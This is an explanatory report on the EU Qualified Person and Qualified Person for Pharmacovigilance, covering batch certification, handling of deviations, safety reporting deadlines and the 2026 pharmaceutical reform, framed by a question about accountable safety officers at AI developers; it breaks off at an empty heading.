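# Qualified persons in EU medicines law, and whether AI developers could have a legally accountable safety officer

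## What are the two qualified persons, and why does EU medicines law require them?

European Union law requires drug companies to name individuals, not departments or committees, to two posts. The Qualified Person (QP) certifies each batch of a medicine before the company may release it. The Qualified Person for Pharmacovigilance (QPPV) is responsible for the company's system for monitoring the safety of its medicines once patients take them. This report refers to the two together as "qualified persons". Both have duties under the law as well as under a contract with the company. Their liability, meaning the sanctions or damages they can face for failing in those duties, is a separate matter and depends heavily on national law.

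A regulator might want to copy the arrangement for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A named safety officer at such a company would be recognised by the regulator and personally liable for defined safety duties. Whether this would work for AI depends a good deal on the system around the two posts in medicine, because neither post works alone.

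### From approval to the pharmacy

A company needs a regulator's permission, called a marketing authorisation, before it can sell a blood-pressure tablet in the EU. It can apply to a member state's national medicines regulator (the competent authority) or use the EU-wide route, where the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses the application and the European Commission decides. Under either route, a medicine gets an authorisation only if its benefits outweigh its risks, after an assessment of its quality, safety and efficacy. The Council of the European Union's *Directive on the Union code relating to medicinal products for human use* (2026), a compromise text for the law that will replace today's, includes this test as a fundamental principle.

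The authorisation also fixes what the tablet contains, how the factory makes it, which tests it has to pass and what doctors may use it for. So from the day of approval, anyone who later handles a real tablet can compare it with a written description of the correct one.

Making the tablets requires a different permission, a manufacturing authorisation, which allows a company to make or import medicines at a given site. The site has to follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), the binding principles and detailed guidelines for making medicines to a consistent quality. The company that holds the marketing authorisation may run the factory itself or pay a contractor to do it.

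The factory makes medicines in batches. A batch is a defined quantity that comes out of one process and should be uniform, such as half a million tablets from one mix of powder. The factory cannot test every tablet, because many of the tests destroy the tablet. It tests a sample and relies for the rest on its records of what went into the mix, at what temperature, on which machine, and what went wrong.

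The EU's general code on medicines for human use is *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001). Renger and Schmidt's *The Role of the Qualified Person in European Pharmaceutical Regulations* (2010) explains that, under Article 51, the QP must certify in a register that the manufacturer made and checked each batch in line with national law and the marketing authorisation. The company may not sell or export a batch without that entry.

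After the tablets are released, some patients who take them fall ill, though many of them would have fallen ill anyway. Pharmacovigilance is the work of collecting and assessing reports of harm from medicines in use, and acting on them. In the wording that applied in 2007, Article 103 of *Directive 2001/83/EC* made the QPPV responsible for a system that collects every suspected adverse reaction reported to the company's staff and sales representatives. The QPPV was also responsible for answering the authorities' questions about the medicine's benefits and risks. Later amendments changed the pharmacovigilance rules but kept the QPPV role.

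The two requirements attach to different authorisations, though one large company often holds both. The holder of a manufacturing authorisation must have a QP, and the holder of a marketing authorisation must have a QPPV. A firm that owns the rights to the blood-pressure tablet but buys every tablet from a contract factory therefore needs its own QPPV, and the factory's QP certifies the batches. A factory that only makes other companies' medicines needs a QP but no QPPV. An importer of tablets from outside the EU counts as a manufacturer for this purpose, so it also needs a QP. For both roles, the directive obliges the company to have the person "permanently and continuously at his disposal", so a gap between postholders is itself a breach.

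### Approval, conformity and monitoring

EU law divides responsibility for a medicine's safety among three parties. The regulator decides whether the medicine is acceptable, the QP certifies that each batch conforms to what the regulator approved, and the QPPV monitors the medicine's safety once it is in use.

Suppose the approval was sound and last month's batch was fine, but the factory now presses a batch of tablets with half the active ingredient. Sampling or the production records ought to reveal the error, and the QP is the last person in the company who must sign off the batch before it goes on the market. The regulator assessed the tablet once, perhaps years ago, and inspects the site only from time to time.

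Now suppose instead that every tablet is made correctly, but the drug damages the liver of one patient in 10,000, and that 3,000 people took it in clinical trials. The chance that the trials included even one such case is 1 − 0.9999^3000, or about 26%, and a single case would be hard to tell from bad luck. Once a million people take the drug, about 100 of them will suffer liver damage, and somebody who collects the reports in one place has a chance of seeing the pattern. A competent regulator could have missed the problem, and a careful QP could not have caught it, because each harmful tablet matches its description. Only monitoring, which is the QPPV's job, can find it.

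A medicine may also have been approved when it should not have been, because the trials were weak or the benefit was too small for the risk. The regulator is responsible for that error. A QP who thinks the trials were poor has no mandate to reject conforming batches for that reason, and a QP who signs is not vouching that the medicine is worth taking. The QP certifies that the batch is the product the regulator approved, made the way the regulator was told it would be made. This promise is narrower than the phrase "qualified person" might suggest, which is part of why one person can make it. The QP certifies against a written standard for which someone else has already taken responsibility.

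The three judgements affect one another. If the QPPV's system detects liver damage, the company has to tell the authorities, who can add a warning, restrict the permitted uses or withdraw the authorisation. If they change the approved product, the next batch must meet a different standard. A faulty batch that the QP missed may come to light only through a cluster of complaints from one region. Conformity is also not always clear-cut. Renger and Schmidt note that EMA had to publish a paper on how QPs should respond when a batch departs slightly from the details in the marketing authorisation, which suggests that such departures were common enough to cause difficulty.

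### Where the two posts came from

According to the Council of the European Union, European medicines law began in 1965 to protect public health and to create a common market in medicines. It was a response to the thalidomide disaster. Many women took this sedative during pregnancy after it went on sale in West Germany in 1957, and it caused severe malformations in thousands of babies before its maker withdrew it in 1961. The disaster is why states wanted to examine a medicine before its sale and to hear about harm afterwards, but it does not explain why the law requires a QP. A QP would have certified the thalidomide tablets, because they contained what they were supposed to contain.

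The danger a QP guards against looks more like what happened in Britain in 1972, when patients at a hospital in Devonport died after receiving intravenous fluid from a batch that the factory had not properly sterilised. The product was ordinary and nobody doubted its value. Britain joined the European Community only the following year, so the case illustrates the risk but doesn't explain the origin of the European rule.

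That rule dates from 1975. Renger and Schmidt trace the post to the "second Pharma Directive" of that year, which they number 75/318/EEC. They probably mean 75/319/EEC, adopted the same day, which lawyers usually call the second directive and credit with the rules on manufacture. According to its title in their own reference list, 75/318/EEC deals with standards for testing medicines. The year is not in doubt, and it matters more than the number. As Renger and Schmidt point out, the QP is older than any common European code of GMP, so the Community made a person answerable for each batch before it had agreed in detail on how batches should be made.

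Renger and Schmidt argue that making an individual responsible, as well as the company, has a practical use. If a batch turns out to be defective, the authority can go straight to the person who certified it. The directive supports this by requiring that the register stay available to inspectors for at least five years. Renger and Schmidt contrast the EU system with the United States, where the rules give comparable tasks to a company's quality control unit and no individual takes on the QP's personal responsibility and liability. Their account has some weight because both knew the system from the inside, but Renger chaired the advisory board of the European QP Association when he wrote it, and the article offers no cases or figures to show that having a named individual has made recalls faster. They also claim that the post exists nowhere outside the EU, although they write earlier in the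 article that it is missing from "almost all" other countries, and Britain has kept its QPs since leaving the EU.

EU law also requires QPs because a common market in medicines would work poorly if each member state retested every batch that crossed its border. Once a QP in one state has signed the control reports for an imported batch, the other states accept the reports and do not repeat the tests. They therefore have to trust a signature from a factory that their own inspectors may never have visited, and setting minimum qualifications for the signatory is one way to build that trust.

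The QPPV came later, probably with the 1993 legislation that began Community rules on pharmacovigilance. Writers often date the post to 2004, when the EU last overhauled its medicines law, but this looks too late. In the January 2007 text of Article 103 of *Directive 2001/83/EC*, the sentence that obliges the marketing authorisation holder to have a QPPV carries no mark of amendment, so it most likely dates from the directive's adoption in November 2001. The next sentence, which requires the QPPV to live in the Community, does carry a mark, and a change there may be why people remember 2004. The post is probably older than the directive, which mostly gathered earlier directives into a single code.

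The two roles were therefore introduced about eighteen years apart. For most of that time, European law made someone responsible for whether a medicine was made correctly, but didn't require any particular person at company level to answer for whether it was harming people.

### The law at the end of 2026

*Directive 2001/83/EC* still governs both posts, although its replacement has been adopted. The Commission proposed the reform in April 2023, and Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached political agreement on 11 December 2025, according to EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*. The Council adopted its formal position on 28 September 2026 and Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November, according to *EU Pharma Package Approved* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Loyens & Loeff. Parliament's President simply announced in the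 chamber that the package was deemed adopted, 24 Chasa reported in *ЕП затяга контрола върху доставките на лекарства*. The 592 votes in favour reported that day were for a separate law on critical medicines, according to The Brussels Times.

The final text, Directive 2026/2649, came out on 3 December 2026 and repeals the 2001 directive (InfoEUROPA's *Directiva código de la Unión sobre medicamentos de uso humano*, 2026). A new regulation on medicines accompanies it. The package enters into force on 23 December 2026 (RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month*, 2026). Member states then have 24 months to write the directive into their own law, as D Young & Co explain, and most of the new rules will start to apply in December 2028, according to Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica*. The provisions that start sooner cover matters such as medicine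 shortages and incentives for new antibiotics. In the meantime the existing rules continue to apply, as Arthur Cox's *EU Pharma Package* (2026) advises companies, so on this timetable a QP who certifies a batch in 2027 will do so under the old directive.

More exactly, the QP will do so under the national law that implements the old directive, and QPs will still act under national law from 2028. A directive binds the member states, which then pass their own laws for the companies and people on their territory. Renger and Schmidt found that the QP's basic role was the same everywhere, but that states differed in how they trained and appointed QPs and in what they let them delegate. The reform again uses a directive, which allows such differences. The Council of the European Union's compromise text cites a 2019 expert opinion that found no support among member states for turning the directive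 into a regulation, which would apply directly and in the same words in every country.

Much of the detail is also still to come. EMA plans to write guidance with the Commission and the national authorities during the transition, and quality and manufacturing is one of the six strands of that work.

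## What must the Qualified Person do before a batch may be sold?

A packed batch of blood-pressure tablets stays in a warehouse until a QP certifies it. Two texts set out what the QP must do first. Article 51 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) states the duty in a few paragraphs. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), a part of the EU's GMP guide that has applied since April 2016, explains in twelve pages how to carry it out.

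Article 51 binds companies and QPs through national law, while Annex 16 is guidance on how to read that law, and many of its instructions use "should". A directly applicable regulation has covered QP certification of veterinary medicines since July 2026, and it uses "shall" instead of "should", according to Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers*. Medicines for people still depend on the softer wording, though a QP who ignored it would have to justify that at the next inspection.

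Article 51 makes the QP responsible "for securing" that the manufacturer made and checked the batch properly. The QP does not have to make or check it personally, and most of Annex 16 is about how the QP can take responsibility for other people's work.

### Three personal duties and twenty-one others

The European Commission lists only three things that the QP must personally ensure before certifying a batch. The manufacturing authorisation must permit the certification, the QP must meet any extra duties under national law, and the certification must be recorded in the register. All three are legal formalities, and none requires the QP to examine the medicine or its test results.

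The main requirements are in a second list of twenty-one points. The QP is responsible for these too, but may delegate the tasks to trained staff or outside parties. Several concern materials. The ingredients and packaging must come from the sources named in the marketing authorisation and meet its specifications, and the maker of the active substance must have followed GMP. Others concern the factory's work on this batch. The records must be complete, the processes must still be in the state in which the company validated them (showed that they give consistent results), and the finished tablets must pass the tests in the marketing authorisation. The packs must carry the safety features that help pharmacists spot fakes.

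Some of the points concern more than the batch itself. The QP needs a record of the whole supply chain up to certification, preferably as a diagram that includes subcontractors for critical steps such as sterilising components. Somebody has to check that current complaints and recalls do not undermine the case for certifying this batch, and that tablets the company has kept from earlier batches remain stable when retested over time.

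If a QP spent a whole eight-hour day certifying ten batches, each batch would get 48 minutes, or a little over two minutes for each of the twenty-one points. These numbers are invented, but they show why the QP has to delegate. Annex 16 allows the QP to rely on the company's pharmaceutical quality system, meaning all its procedures, records and internal checks, but calls for the QP to have "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded".

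The guidance does not say how much assurance is enough. A QP's certification is only about as reliable as the system behind it. If that system doesn't test for a contaminant, a careful QP can in good faith certify a batch that later turns out to contain it.

The guidance does require any QP involved to know in detail the steps for which they take responsibility. They should also be able to prove continuing training in the type of product, the production process and changes to GMP. A QP who has spent ten years on tablets therefore can't start certifying sterile injections without further training, whatever their formal qualifications.

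### Other sites, other QPs and other people's audits

Most medicines are made at more than one site. One company might press blood-pressure tablets, another pack them, and a third test them. Every manufacturing site in the EU needs at least one QP, but only one QP certifies the finished batch. That person must be a QP of a manufacturer or importer described in the marketing authorisation.

The others sign what the European Commission calls a confirmation, a statement that a particular stage complied with GMP and with the written agreement between the companies. The model form identifies the product, the stage, the batch number and the site, and the QP who signs it takes responsibility for that stage. If the confirmation also covers compliance with the marketing authorisation, the QP should have access to the relevant parts of the authorisation. A contract packer may well lack that access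 otherwise, because someone else holds the authorisation.

The certifying QP can then either take full responsibility for every stage or share it with the QPs who confirmed their own stages. Sharing requires a document that all the parties have formally agreed, and it should specify who assesses the effect of any deviation. This is sensible, because each QP might otherwise assume that the other had looked at a problem at the packing site, for example.

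Even when QPs at several sites share the work, the certifying QP must ensure that all the necessary steps took place under accepted quality systems. The packer's QP is therefore responsible for the packing, and the certifying QP is responsible for having had good reason to rely on that QP's confirmation. Annex 16 does not settle how an authority or a court should divide the blame when a confirmation is false.

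Audits raise the same difficulty at a greater distance. The factory that makes the active substance may be on another continent, and the QP may never go there. Annex 16 allows the QP to rely on an audit by a third party, under conditions:

- The report has to describe in detail the areas that the auditors examined, including the production and quality control procedures for the material in question.
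- Someone has to assess the report and approve it in writing, and the QP should ensure that this has happened.
- The QP should have access to all the documents needed to review the outcome, and should know the result of any audit with a critical impact on quality before certifying the batches it affects.
- Auditors should return at intervals that depend on the risk.

An audit report that nobody at the company has read would not meet these conditions. But the guidance does not set how often audits must be repeated or the minimum time auditors must spend on site, so two QPs could both follow the guidance while relying on quite different amounts of evidence.

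### The signature and the warehouse

The European Commission divides batch release into three steps. Staff check the manufacture and testing of the batch, a QP certifies it, and then someone transfers it to saleable stock or exports it. Certification is the decision about quality. The physical transfer takes place in a warehouse, which may be at a different company in a different country.

The certificate gives the product's name, strength and pack size, the batch number, the destination countries and the QP's name, signature and date. In its one substantive sentence, the QP declares that every manufacturing stage was in "full compliance" with GMP and, for destination countries in the EU, with the marketing authorisation there. The QP also enters the certification in the register, which must stay available to inspectors for at least five years, or longer if the member state requires it.

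Until the QP certifies a batch, it stays at the manufacturing site or travels under quarantine to another site that the competent authority has approved for the purpose. The company needs safeguards against releasing the batch by accident, such as a locked, labelled cage or a validated computer system that blocks the stock. If the warehouse is at a different site, the QP should notify it of the certification formally and unambiguously, under an agreement that sets out how the notice reaches the warehouse.

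Distinguishing certification from release helps to locate the fault when something goes wrong. If a QP certifies batch 1041 but a warehouse worker ships batch 1042, the error is in the release rather than the certification, so the investigation should start with the stock controls. A company may also leave a certified batch in the warehouse for commercial reasons, because certification permits a sale without requiring one.

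For some vaccines and blood products, a government laboratory may also have to clear each batch. Annex 16 leaves that procedure to other rules, but the QP still has to certify these batches. Traders who buy medicines in one member state and repackage them for sale in another also need a QP. That QP certifies the repackaging, and the authority in the destination market must have approved the operation.

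### Tablets from outside the EU

If the tablets come from outside the EU, Article 51 also requires each batch to be tested inside a member state. The tests must include a full qualitative analysis (what is in it), a quantitative analysis of at least all the active substances (how much of each), and any other tests needed to show that the batch meets the marketing authorisation. This applies even if the factory abroad has already done the same tests, and even if the medicine was originally made in the EU and is being reimported.

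The QP may be relieved of responsibility for carrying out the tests only if the EU has made an arrangement with the exporting country. The arrangement must ensure that manufacturers there meet GMP standards at least equivalent to the EU's, and that the tests have been done before export. Switzerland, Japan and the United States are among the countries with such agreements. The QP still certifies the batch, but in effect governments, rather than individual QPs, decide whether to trust a foreign regulator instead of repeating the tests.

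Where full testing does apply, its value depends on how well the sample represents the batch. If the tablets spend five weeks in a hot shipping container while the sample flies to Europe overnight in a cool box, the test won't show whether heat damaged the tablets that patients will take. The European Commission allows companies to take samples at the foreign factory, but only with a documented justification, and the samples should travel under conditions equivalent to those of the batch. The justification should include an audit of the foreign site and a scientific study that compares samples taken there with samples taken after arrival. The company should also keep testing samples from arriving stock at random. It should report any unexpected result to the authority that supervises the certifying site and investigate it as a possible quality defect.

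Annex 16 also allows QPs to base their decisions on the tests of the first batch to arrive when several imported batches come from the same bulk product, for example one lot of tablets packed for five countries. They need a documented justification, plus evidence that the later batches were transported and stored under the right conditions, that nobody tampered with them, and that they match their labels.

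### When the factory departs from the approved process

Production can depart from the marketing authorisation when a machine stops, an operator misreads an instruction, or a room gets too warm for an hour. Rejecting every affected batch would destroy a lot of good medicine and sometimes leave patients without it, but the authorisation would not mean much if the QP could excuse any departure. The third section of Annex 16 is meant to set out which departures the QP may excuse.

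A QP "may consider" certifying a batch despite a deviation in the manufacturing process or testing methods if the deviation was unexpected and the active substance, other ingredients, packaging and finished product all meet their registered specifications. The company should investigate the deviation thoroughly and correct its root cause. It should also assess the possible effect on quality, safety and efficacy, and find it negligible. Biological medicines call for extra caution because small changes in manufacturing can have unpredicted effects.

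These conditions leave the QP no discretion in several situations. If the finished tablets fail a registered specification, the exception does not apply, however harmless or well explained the failure. Planned departures don't qualify either, because the exception covers only unexpected ones. A company that wants to work differently must apply to change its marketing authorisation. If the assessment finds an effect that is more than negligible, the QP cannot certify the batch, even if the medicine is scarce or most of the tablets are probably fine.

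Deciding whether a deviation is "negligible" takes judgement, and the guidance sets no numerical threshold. The certificate's model wording declares full compliance and has no line for deviations. The guidance and the certificate are therefore consistent only if a batch with a negligible, properly investigated deviation counts as compliant. The Commission presumably intended this, but a reader who saw only the certificate would not know that a deviation had occurred.

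### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A factory makes 500,000 tablets, each labelled as containing 10 mg of the active substance. The marketing authorisation sets two relevant limits. The assay measures the average content of a sample, and its result must be between 95% and 105% of the labelled amount. When the laboratory measures 30 tablets one by one, each must contain between 85% and 115% of that amount.

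The approved process requires the powder to be mixed for 20 minutes. For this batch, the motor cut out after 14 minutes, and the operator did not notice and sent the powder on to the tablet press. The next morning, a supervisor saw from the machine's log that mixing had stopped early. The assay result is 98.7%, well within the limit.

That result is necessary, but an average can completely hide poor mixing, which leaves too much drug in some tablets and too little in others. The QP needs evidence about individual tablets from the start, middle and end of the run, and a comparison with earlier batches. The QP also needs the log, an explanation of why the motor stopped and why nobody noticed, proof of the repair, and whatever the company knows about how long the powder takes to mix. A written risk assessment should bring all of this together and address whether to add the batch to the programme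 that tracks how tablets age.

Here are two ways in which the evidence might turn out.

| Evidence (invented figures) | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Assay (limit 95–105%) | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Lowest and highest of 30 tablets (limit 85–115%) | 95.4% and 102.1% | 86.0% and 112.5% |
| Standard deviation between tablets | 1.7 points | 6.5 points |
| Usual standard deviation in earlier batches | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
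| Earlier mixing studies | Powder uniform after 12 minutes | No data below 18 minutes |
| Cause of the stoppage | Found and repaired | Found and repaired |
| Decision | Certify | Refuse |

In case A the tablets vary no more than usual, and the mixing studies explain why. The QP can accept that the effect was negligible and certify the batch, with the investigation on file. The wording "may consider" also allows a more cautious QP to ask for further tests first.

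Case B is harder because every registered result is still within its limit, so the QP could in principle use the exception. But the tablets vary more than three times as much as usual. If the content of the whole batch follows a normal distribution with this average and spread, about 2.4% of the tablets, or nearly 12,000, fall outside 85–115%. The chance that a random sample of 30 contains none of them is 0.976^30, or about 48%, so a batch like this would fail the second test about half the time. A QP can't reasonably call that negligible, and should refuse.

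If the assay were 94.6% instead, the laboratory should first investigate whether it had made a mistake, such as a wrong dilution. If the result stands, the QP must refuse to certify the batch, because the regulator set the limit and the QP has no authority to change it. This applies even in case A, where the tablets are uniform and a shortfall of 0.4 points would probably harm nobody.

If the same motor cuts out again the following month, the company will struggle to argue that the stoppage was unexpected or that it had corrected the root cause. If the company concludes that 14 minutes of mixing is enough, it can ask the regulator to approve that time.

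### Medicines for clinical trials

The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, a separate law from 2014, also requires a QP to certify each batch of an experimental medicine before volunteers or patients in a trial receive it. The European Commission applies the principles of Annex 16 to these medicines too, except where the law differs or more specific guidance applies.

The main difference is that the QP checks a batch of an experimental medicine against the trial's authorisation and a product specification file, because the medicine has no marketing authorisation yet. The file collects the instructions for making, packing and testing the medicine. This standard is less settled than the one for a tablet that has been on sale for years, because the company may still be changing the dose or recipe during the trials.

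The Qualified Person otherwise makes the same narrow promise, that the capsules contain what the trial's organisers told the authorities they would contain. They can therefore certify a batch before the product is proven, but only if somebody has written down what the product is supposed to be.

### What the new directive adds

The 2026 reform changes little here for an ordinary factory. In the compromise text that the Council of the European Union published in February 2026, the first three paragraphs of Article 153 repeat Article 51 almost word for word, including the import tests, the exemption from those tests under agreements with other countries, and the five-year register. Article 151 now states explicitly that the QP must live and work in the Union.

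The article numbers have probably changed since then. DG SANTE's *A new pharmaceutical framework for Europe* (2026), a presentation by the Commission's health department, described the content as final but warned that legal references might still change. For example, the data protection rules were Articles 80 and 81 in the compromise text, according to Mondaq's *Movement On The Pharma Package*, and Articles 83 and 84 in the version the Council adopted in September, according to Mondaq's *EU Pharmaceutical Package* (2026).

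The main addition concerns decentralised manufacturing. Some new treatments are personalised, and it can make sense to finish making them close to the patient, even at the bedside. Under the ordinary rules, each hospital doing this might need its own manufacturing authorisation and its own QP. The Council of the European Union's text instead allows a central site to hold the authorisation and register the decentralised sites, which then work under the responsibility of the central site's QP.

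The fourth paragraph of Article 153 gives the Qualified Person new duties for decentralised sites. They must supervise the sites' compliance with good manufacturing practice (GMP) and the marketing authorisation, and audit them regularly, including through periodic visits in person. They must confirm in writing that the holder of the manufacturing authorisation has verified each site's compliance with GMP. Once a year they must send the national authority an inventory of changes at each site, and they must immediately report any change that could affect quality or safety.

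Under Annex 16, each EU site has its own QP, and the certifying QP can rely on that colleague's confirmation and on third-party audits. A decentralised site, by contrast, may have only a designated local contact. If a central site served 40 hospitals and its QP spent two days a year at each, the visits alone would take 80 working days, more than a third of the QP's working year.

When a company registers a decentralised site, it must prove that the QP has enough resources to supervise it, "commensurate with the number of decentralised sites and their activity". It must also give the QP access to the sites' premises, documents and electronic systems. The text sets no maximum number of sites per QP, so the national authorities will have to decide case by case when one person has taken on too many. The authorities can still inspect the decentralised sites themselves, and can refuse to register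 a site or remove it from the register.

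## What does the Qualified Person for Pharmacovigilance answer for?

Article 104 of *Directive 2001/83/EC* makes the QPPV responsible for "the establishment and maintenance of the pharmacovigilance system", which has to run for as long as the company holds a marketing authorisation. The QPPV's work is therefore continuous, whereas a QP's work on a batch ends with a signature in the register. The QPPV must live and work in the EU, and the company must have one at all times.

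The directive used to list the QPPV's tasks. An amendment adopted in 2010 moved the rule from Article 103 to Article 104 and replaced the list with a general responsibility for the pharmacovigilance system. This made the post broader but vaguer, because the new wording alone does not specify the QPPV's day-to-day work.

Implementing Regulation 520/2012 and EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module I* (2012) supply the detail. The regulation, unlike the directive, applies without national legislation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025) amended it, and most of the changes have applied since 12 February 2026. Module I is guidance. Its 2012 text was still current in August 2025, because the history up to that month in EMA's *Guidelines on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Introductory cover note* (2025) records revisions of many other modules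 but none of Module I.

The 2026 reform will probably change little about the post. The Commission's 2023 proposal for the new directive kept the essentials of Article 104, including the requirements that the QPPV be permanently available, live in the EU and be responsible for the pharmacovigilance system. When Parliament approved the package, The Brussels Times' *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs* and ANSA's *Via libera alle nuove norme per il settore farmaceutico dell'Ue* reported changes to shortages, incentives and EMA's procedures, and neither mentioned the QPPV. The omission is only weak evidence of no change, because short news reports would leave out a small one. The Council of the European Union wanted medicines for rare diseases and for children to meet the same pharmacovigilance requirements as other medicines, which suggests that a small company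 with one rare-disease drug will still need a QPPV.

### One person for each system

*Decision No. 15/22.04.2013* (2013), through which Romania's medicines agency (NAMMD) adopted Module I, specifies that the QPPV is a natural person. A company therefore can't appoint a consultancy firm to the post, though it can appoint someone who works for one. Each pharmacovigilance system has exactly one QPPV, but one person may serve several companies or systems if they can fulfil all the duties. The guidance sets no maximum, so a freelancer could in principle be QPPV for eight small firms with one old product each.

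Module I also makes the QPPV the authorities' single contact point for pharmacovigilance, 24 hours a day. If a hospital tells the national authority on a Saturday night that three patients have died after taking the same medicine, the authority needs to be able to ask the company at once how many similar cases it knows of. The company must have a back-up for when the QPPV is unavailable, and the authority should be able to reach that person through the QPPV's contact details. If only a database specialist can extract the figures, NAMMD expects the company to allow for that in its night and weekend arrangements.

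A national authority may also ask for a local contact person, who reports to the QPPV on pharmacovigilance but may have a different line manager. Belgium, for example, requires this person to work in Belgium and have the language skills to deal with local partners and the QPPV, according to EMA's *Information on the Member States requirement for the nomination of a pharmacovigilance contact person*.

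### What the system has to do

Reports of suspected reactions come from doctors, pharmacists, patients, medical journals and the company's own studies. Under the European Commission's amended rules, each report needs at least one identifiable reporter, one identifiable patient, one suspected reaction and one medicine. Staff enter the case in the company's safety database, look for duplicates, ask for missing details and code the symptoms with a standard medical dictionary. A later search for liver problems can then find both a doctor's report of "jaundice" and a patient's report of "yellow skin". The company then sends the case to EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected adverse reactions, which EMA and the national authorities monitor.

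Single cases rarely prove anything, so staff also search for signals. A signal is information that suggests a medicine may cause a harm that nobody had linked to it, or may cause a known harm more often than people thought. The 2025 amendment requires EMA and the national authorities to monitor EudraVigilance continuously. Companies must monitor the EudraVigilance data available to them and use it together with other sources. The amendment deleted a paragraph on how companies handle signals found in the database, and a pilot scheme for signal detection by companies ended. But in its *Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466*, EMA still expects companies to use the data when they validate and evaluate signals, with effort proportionate to the product's safety profile.

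At longer intervals, the company writes a periodic safety update report, in which it reassesses the balance of benefits and risks using all the evidence so far. The report must now also cover how the company has carried out its risk-reduction measures and what it has found about whether they work.

The company plans these measures in a risk management plan, which sets out the medicine's important known and suspected risks, the gaps in the evidence, and what the company will do about them. The plan might include a study of pregnant patients or a warning card for people who take the drug. Medicines authorised before 21 July 2012 do not need a risk management system unless an authority has concerns about them and imposes one. The Commission's 2023 proposal would also have exempted many generic medicines from having their own plan if the original product needed no special measures. The QPPV remains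 responsible for the system even if a change of this kind reduces its paperwork.

The pharmacovigilance system master file describes the whole system, and inspectors can use it to compare what a company does with what it claims to do. The file identifies the QPPV and lists the sites where staff collect reports, look for signals and write the periodic reports. According to an early draft of EMA's guidance on the file, the company keeps it either at its main pharmacovigilance site in the EU or where the QPPV works. Under Module I, the QPPV should have authority over the file and verify that it is accurate and up to date.

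The master file also covers problems with the system. Under Article 104, the company must audit its system regularly, note the main findings in the file, and leave the note there until it has fully carried out the corrections. The company must also record departures from procedure in the file until it resolves them, but since February 2026 this applies only to "major or critical" ones. The change reduces clutter, but it also gives whoever grades the departures some influence over what the file includes, because minor ones no longer need to be recorded.

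Many companies pay contractors to process their reports. The European Commission now requires these contracts to describe each party's role, how they will exchange any safety data, and the arrangements for audits and inspections. A contractor may not subcontract the work without the company's written consent. The company must audit its contractors even if an old contract doesn't yet mention audits.

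### The deadlines

Some of these time limits come from the directive or the implementing regulation. The limit of three working days comes from EMA's guidance.

| Task | Who must do it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Send a serious suspected reaction, from any country, to EudraVigilance | Company | 15 days after learning of it |
| Send a non-serious suspected reaction from the EU | Company | 90 days after learning of it |
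| Notify the authorities of a safety issue that may need urgent action | Company | 3 working days after establishing that it is one |
| Confirm a validated signal that needs further analysis | EMA or a national authority | 30 days after receiving it |
| Submit periodic safety reports | Company | Every 6 months for the first 2 years on the market, yearly for the next 2, then every 3 years, unless the authorities set another schedule |
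| Supply the master file on request | Company | 7 days |
| Register a summary of the results of a safety study that the authorities required | Company | 1 month after completing the final report |

A reaction is legally "serious" if it kills a patient, threatens life, leads to or prolongs a hospital stay, or causes lasting disability or a birth defect, so a severe headache that passes by the evening is non-serious.

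The reporting deadline runs from when anyone at the company, including sales representatives and contractors, learns the four minimum facts. If a representative reads a doctor's email about a serious case and takes a week to pass it on, the safety department has eight days left to report it. The guidance therefore also recommends considering training for staff who don't work on pharmacovigilance, such as those in sales and legal affairs.

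### From a telephone call to a new leaflet

Suppose a million people have now taken the blood-pressure tablet that damages the liver of one patient in 10,000. The dates and figures in this example are invented.

On Monday 1 March 2027, a hospital doctor calls the company's medical information line to report that a 62-year-old woman has come in with jaundice seven weeks after starting the tablet. The employee who answers writes down the doctor's name, the patient's age and sex, the reaction and the product. Those details are enough for a valid report, and the reaction counts as serious because the patient is in hospital. The company has until 16 March to send the case to EudraVigilance.

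The company does not have to establish that the tablet caused the jaundice before it reports the case. A safety officer records the case and calls the doctor back to ask about alcohol, viral hepatitis and other medicines, and whether the patient's blood tests improved after she stopped the tablet. A company physician reviews the answers. Staff send the report on 9 March and will send further details when they arrive.

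The QPPV has probably not seen the case. So far, their job was to make sure that reports from the telephone line reach the safety department, that staff know the four minimum facts, and that somebody would notice a late report.

In June, an analyst runs a routine search. The database holds 2,000 reports about the tablet, of which 24, or 1.2%, mention serious liver injury. Among reports about all other medicines, the share is 0.3%. The proportional reporting ratio is therefore 1.2 ÷ 0.3 = 4. Staff use this ratio to decide what to investigate. It compares reports with reports and leaves out how many people took each medicine, so it does not show that the tablet quadruples the risk of liver injury. The ratio can also rise after publicity about one case, or fall when many reports of a harmless side effect come in.

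Company physicians then read all 24 reports. In nine, the liver injury had another likely cause, such as hepatitis. In six of the others, the liver recovered after the patient stopped taking the tablet, and one of those patients fell ill again after restarting it. That case is much stronger evidence than the ratio that the tablet can injure the liver. If the true number of injuries among a million patients is about 100, doctors have reported fewer than a quarter of them.

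At this point the QPPV has to act. Under Module I, they should keep an overview of each medicine's safety profile and of emerging concerns, and contribute to the company's regulatory response. So they check whether the evaluation is sound and whether the problem is urgent enough for the three-day notice. If someone in the commercial department suggests waiting another six months for better data, the QPPV must be able to prevent that.

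The company decides to propose a warning in the product information and applies to vary its marketing authorisation. The regulator decides whether to accept the wording. It might also want a liver test before treatment, or restrict the tablet to patients who can't take anything else. If patients are in immediate danger, the company can introduce an urgent restriction itself and inform the regulator, which has 24 hours to object. The company must then submit the formal application.

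The regulator could also have found the pattern first. EMA or a national authority would then have 30 days to confirm the signal, and PRAC, EMA's committee on the safety of medicines in use, might ask every company that sells the substance to review its cases. The QPPV would have to make sure the company answered fully and promptly. EMA expects such reviews to include the relevant EudraVigilance data, so a company can't review only the reports in its own files.

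Once the regulator has approved the change, staff print a new leaflet and may send doctors a letter. The QP then certifies new batches against the amended authorisation, including the new leaflet. The next periodic safety report has to describe what the company did and any results showing whether it worked.

### Responsibility for other people's work

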